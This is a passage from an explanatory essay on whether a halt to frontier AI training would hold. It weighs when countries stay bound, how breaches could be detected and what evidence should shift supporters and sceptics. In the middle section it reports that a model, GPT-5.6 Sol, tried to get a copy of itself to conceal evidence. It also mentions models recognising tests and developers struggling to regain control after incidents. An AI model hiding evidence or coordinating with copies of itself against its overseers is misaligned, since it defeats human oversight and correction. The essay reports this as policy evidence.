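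Both failures could happen at once if cautious countries stayed bound while others defected. In the repeated game, *d* was what a party earns each month after a restraint collapses. Let *x* be what a country earns by continuing to obey while a rival trains. If it knows about the breach and is free to leave, it stays only when:

x ≥ d

For most members of the whaling commission, Norway's whaling hardly reduces x, so they can keep the ban in place for decades. A US government that believed China was about to gain a decisive lead would put x far below d. It would stay bound only if at least one of these things were also true:

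- **It doesn't know.** The breach is hidden, or the evidence is too ambiguous to persuade the government.
- **It can't act in time.** Congress has written the halt into law, for example, and opponents of resuming can block repeal.
- **It thinks racing is worse.** It expects a second frontier project to increase the danger by more than it reduces the rival's advantage.

The rival would also need enough chips and expertise to make progress without help from the countries that obeyed. Even then, those countries might soon resume training too, as the United States resumed nuclear testing within weeks of the Soviet Union in 1961. But the United States took nearly eight months to resume tests in the atmosphere, and a developer with enough chips might produce and use another GPT-6 Astra in that time.

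Countries with no frontier developers are the most likely to stay bound for years, because they would give up little. Their laws might remain in force long after the United States and China had resumed frontier training. That would combine both failures, but it would do much less damage than if a leading AI power were still bound.

### Evidence that should change people's minds

The most important disagreement is about the size of the risk. Barnett's optimism in 2023 rested partly on GPT-4, which seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Even so, in the discussion of his essay he put the chance of extinction within a century at 65 per cent if no AI cared about people, and about 25 per cent if some did. He disagreed with supporters mainly about whether training would make AI care. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to get a copy of itself to conceal evidence weaken his case,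 since they suggest that understanding human morality doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Sceptics should take a halt more seriously if such behaviour becomes more common as models improve, or survives attempts to train it away. Supporters should become less worried if evaluators with full access find less of it in each new generation, using tests that the models can't recognise as tests.

The harm done by a pause depends on what AI would do for people in the meantime. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, but a year's halt would cause only the deaths that new models would have prevented. If better models led directly to treatments that passed clinical trials and cut death rates, supporters should accept that waiting does serious harm. Sceptics should accept a longer wait if existing models could deliver most of these gains, or if effective anti-ageing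 treatments arrived without superintelligence.

Supporters and sceptics also disagree about whether a halt would help safety research. Barnett expects safety and ability to advance together, and Bostrom expects safety research to get the best results when it is done on the most capable systems. Supporters of a long halt think researchers need time to understand today's methods or find better ones. Without a halt, researchers could test whether safety work on existing models carries over to later ones by applying techniques developed only on older models, unchanged, to newer ones. If the techniques kept working over several generations, sceptics should expect research during a halt to be useful. If they usually failed, supporters should doubt that a long halt would produce safeguards for models trained after it.

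Governments could also test whether they can detect breaches. One team could try to hide a few thousand chips and a training run in a friendly country while inspectors searched for them. If the inspectors kept succeeding, that should reassure people who fear defection. Supporters of any halt that depends on counting chips should worry if the inspectors kept failing, or if training efficiency improved faster. Barnett's concern would remain unless inspections could work without watching ordinary users.

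Supporters often say that governments can lift an unnecessary halt but nobody can undo extinction. This is a strong argument for some delay but a weaker one for a halt of any length, because people who die waiting can't be brought back either, and a powerful enforcement agency might be hard to dismantle. Bostrom also warns that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later. A national halt with a clear condition for lifting it would provide some evidence. Supporters should put more weight on Barnett's fear if the government met the condition and then refused to lift the halt, and sceptics should put less weight on it if the halt ended as planned. Sceptics should also become more cautious if developers had growing trouble regaining control after AI incidents, since that would suggest that the next mistake might be impossible to correct.
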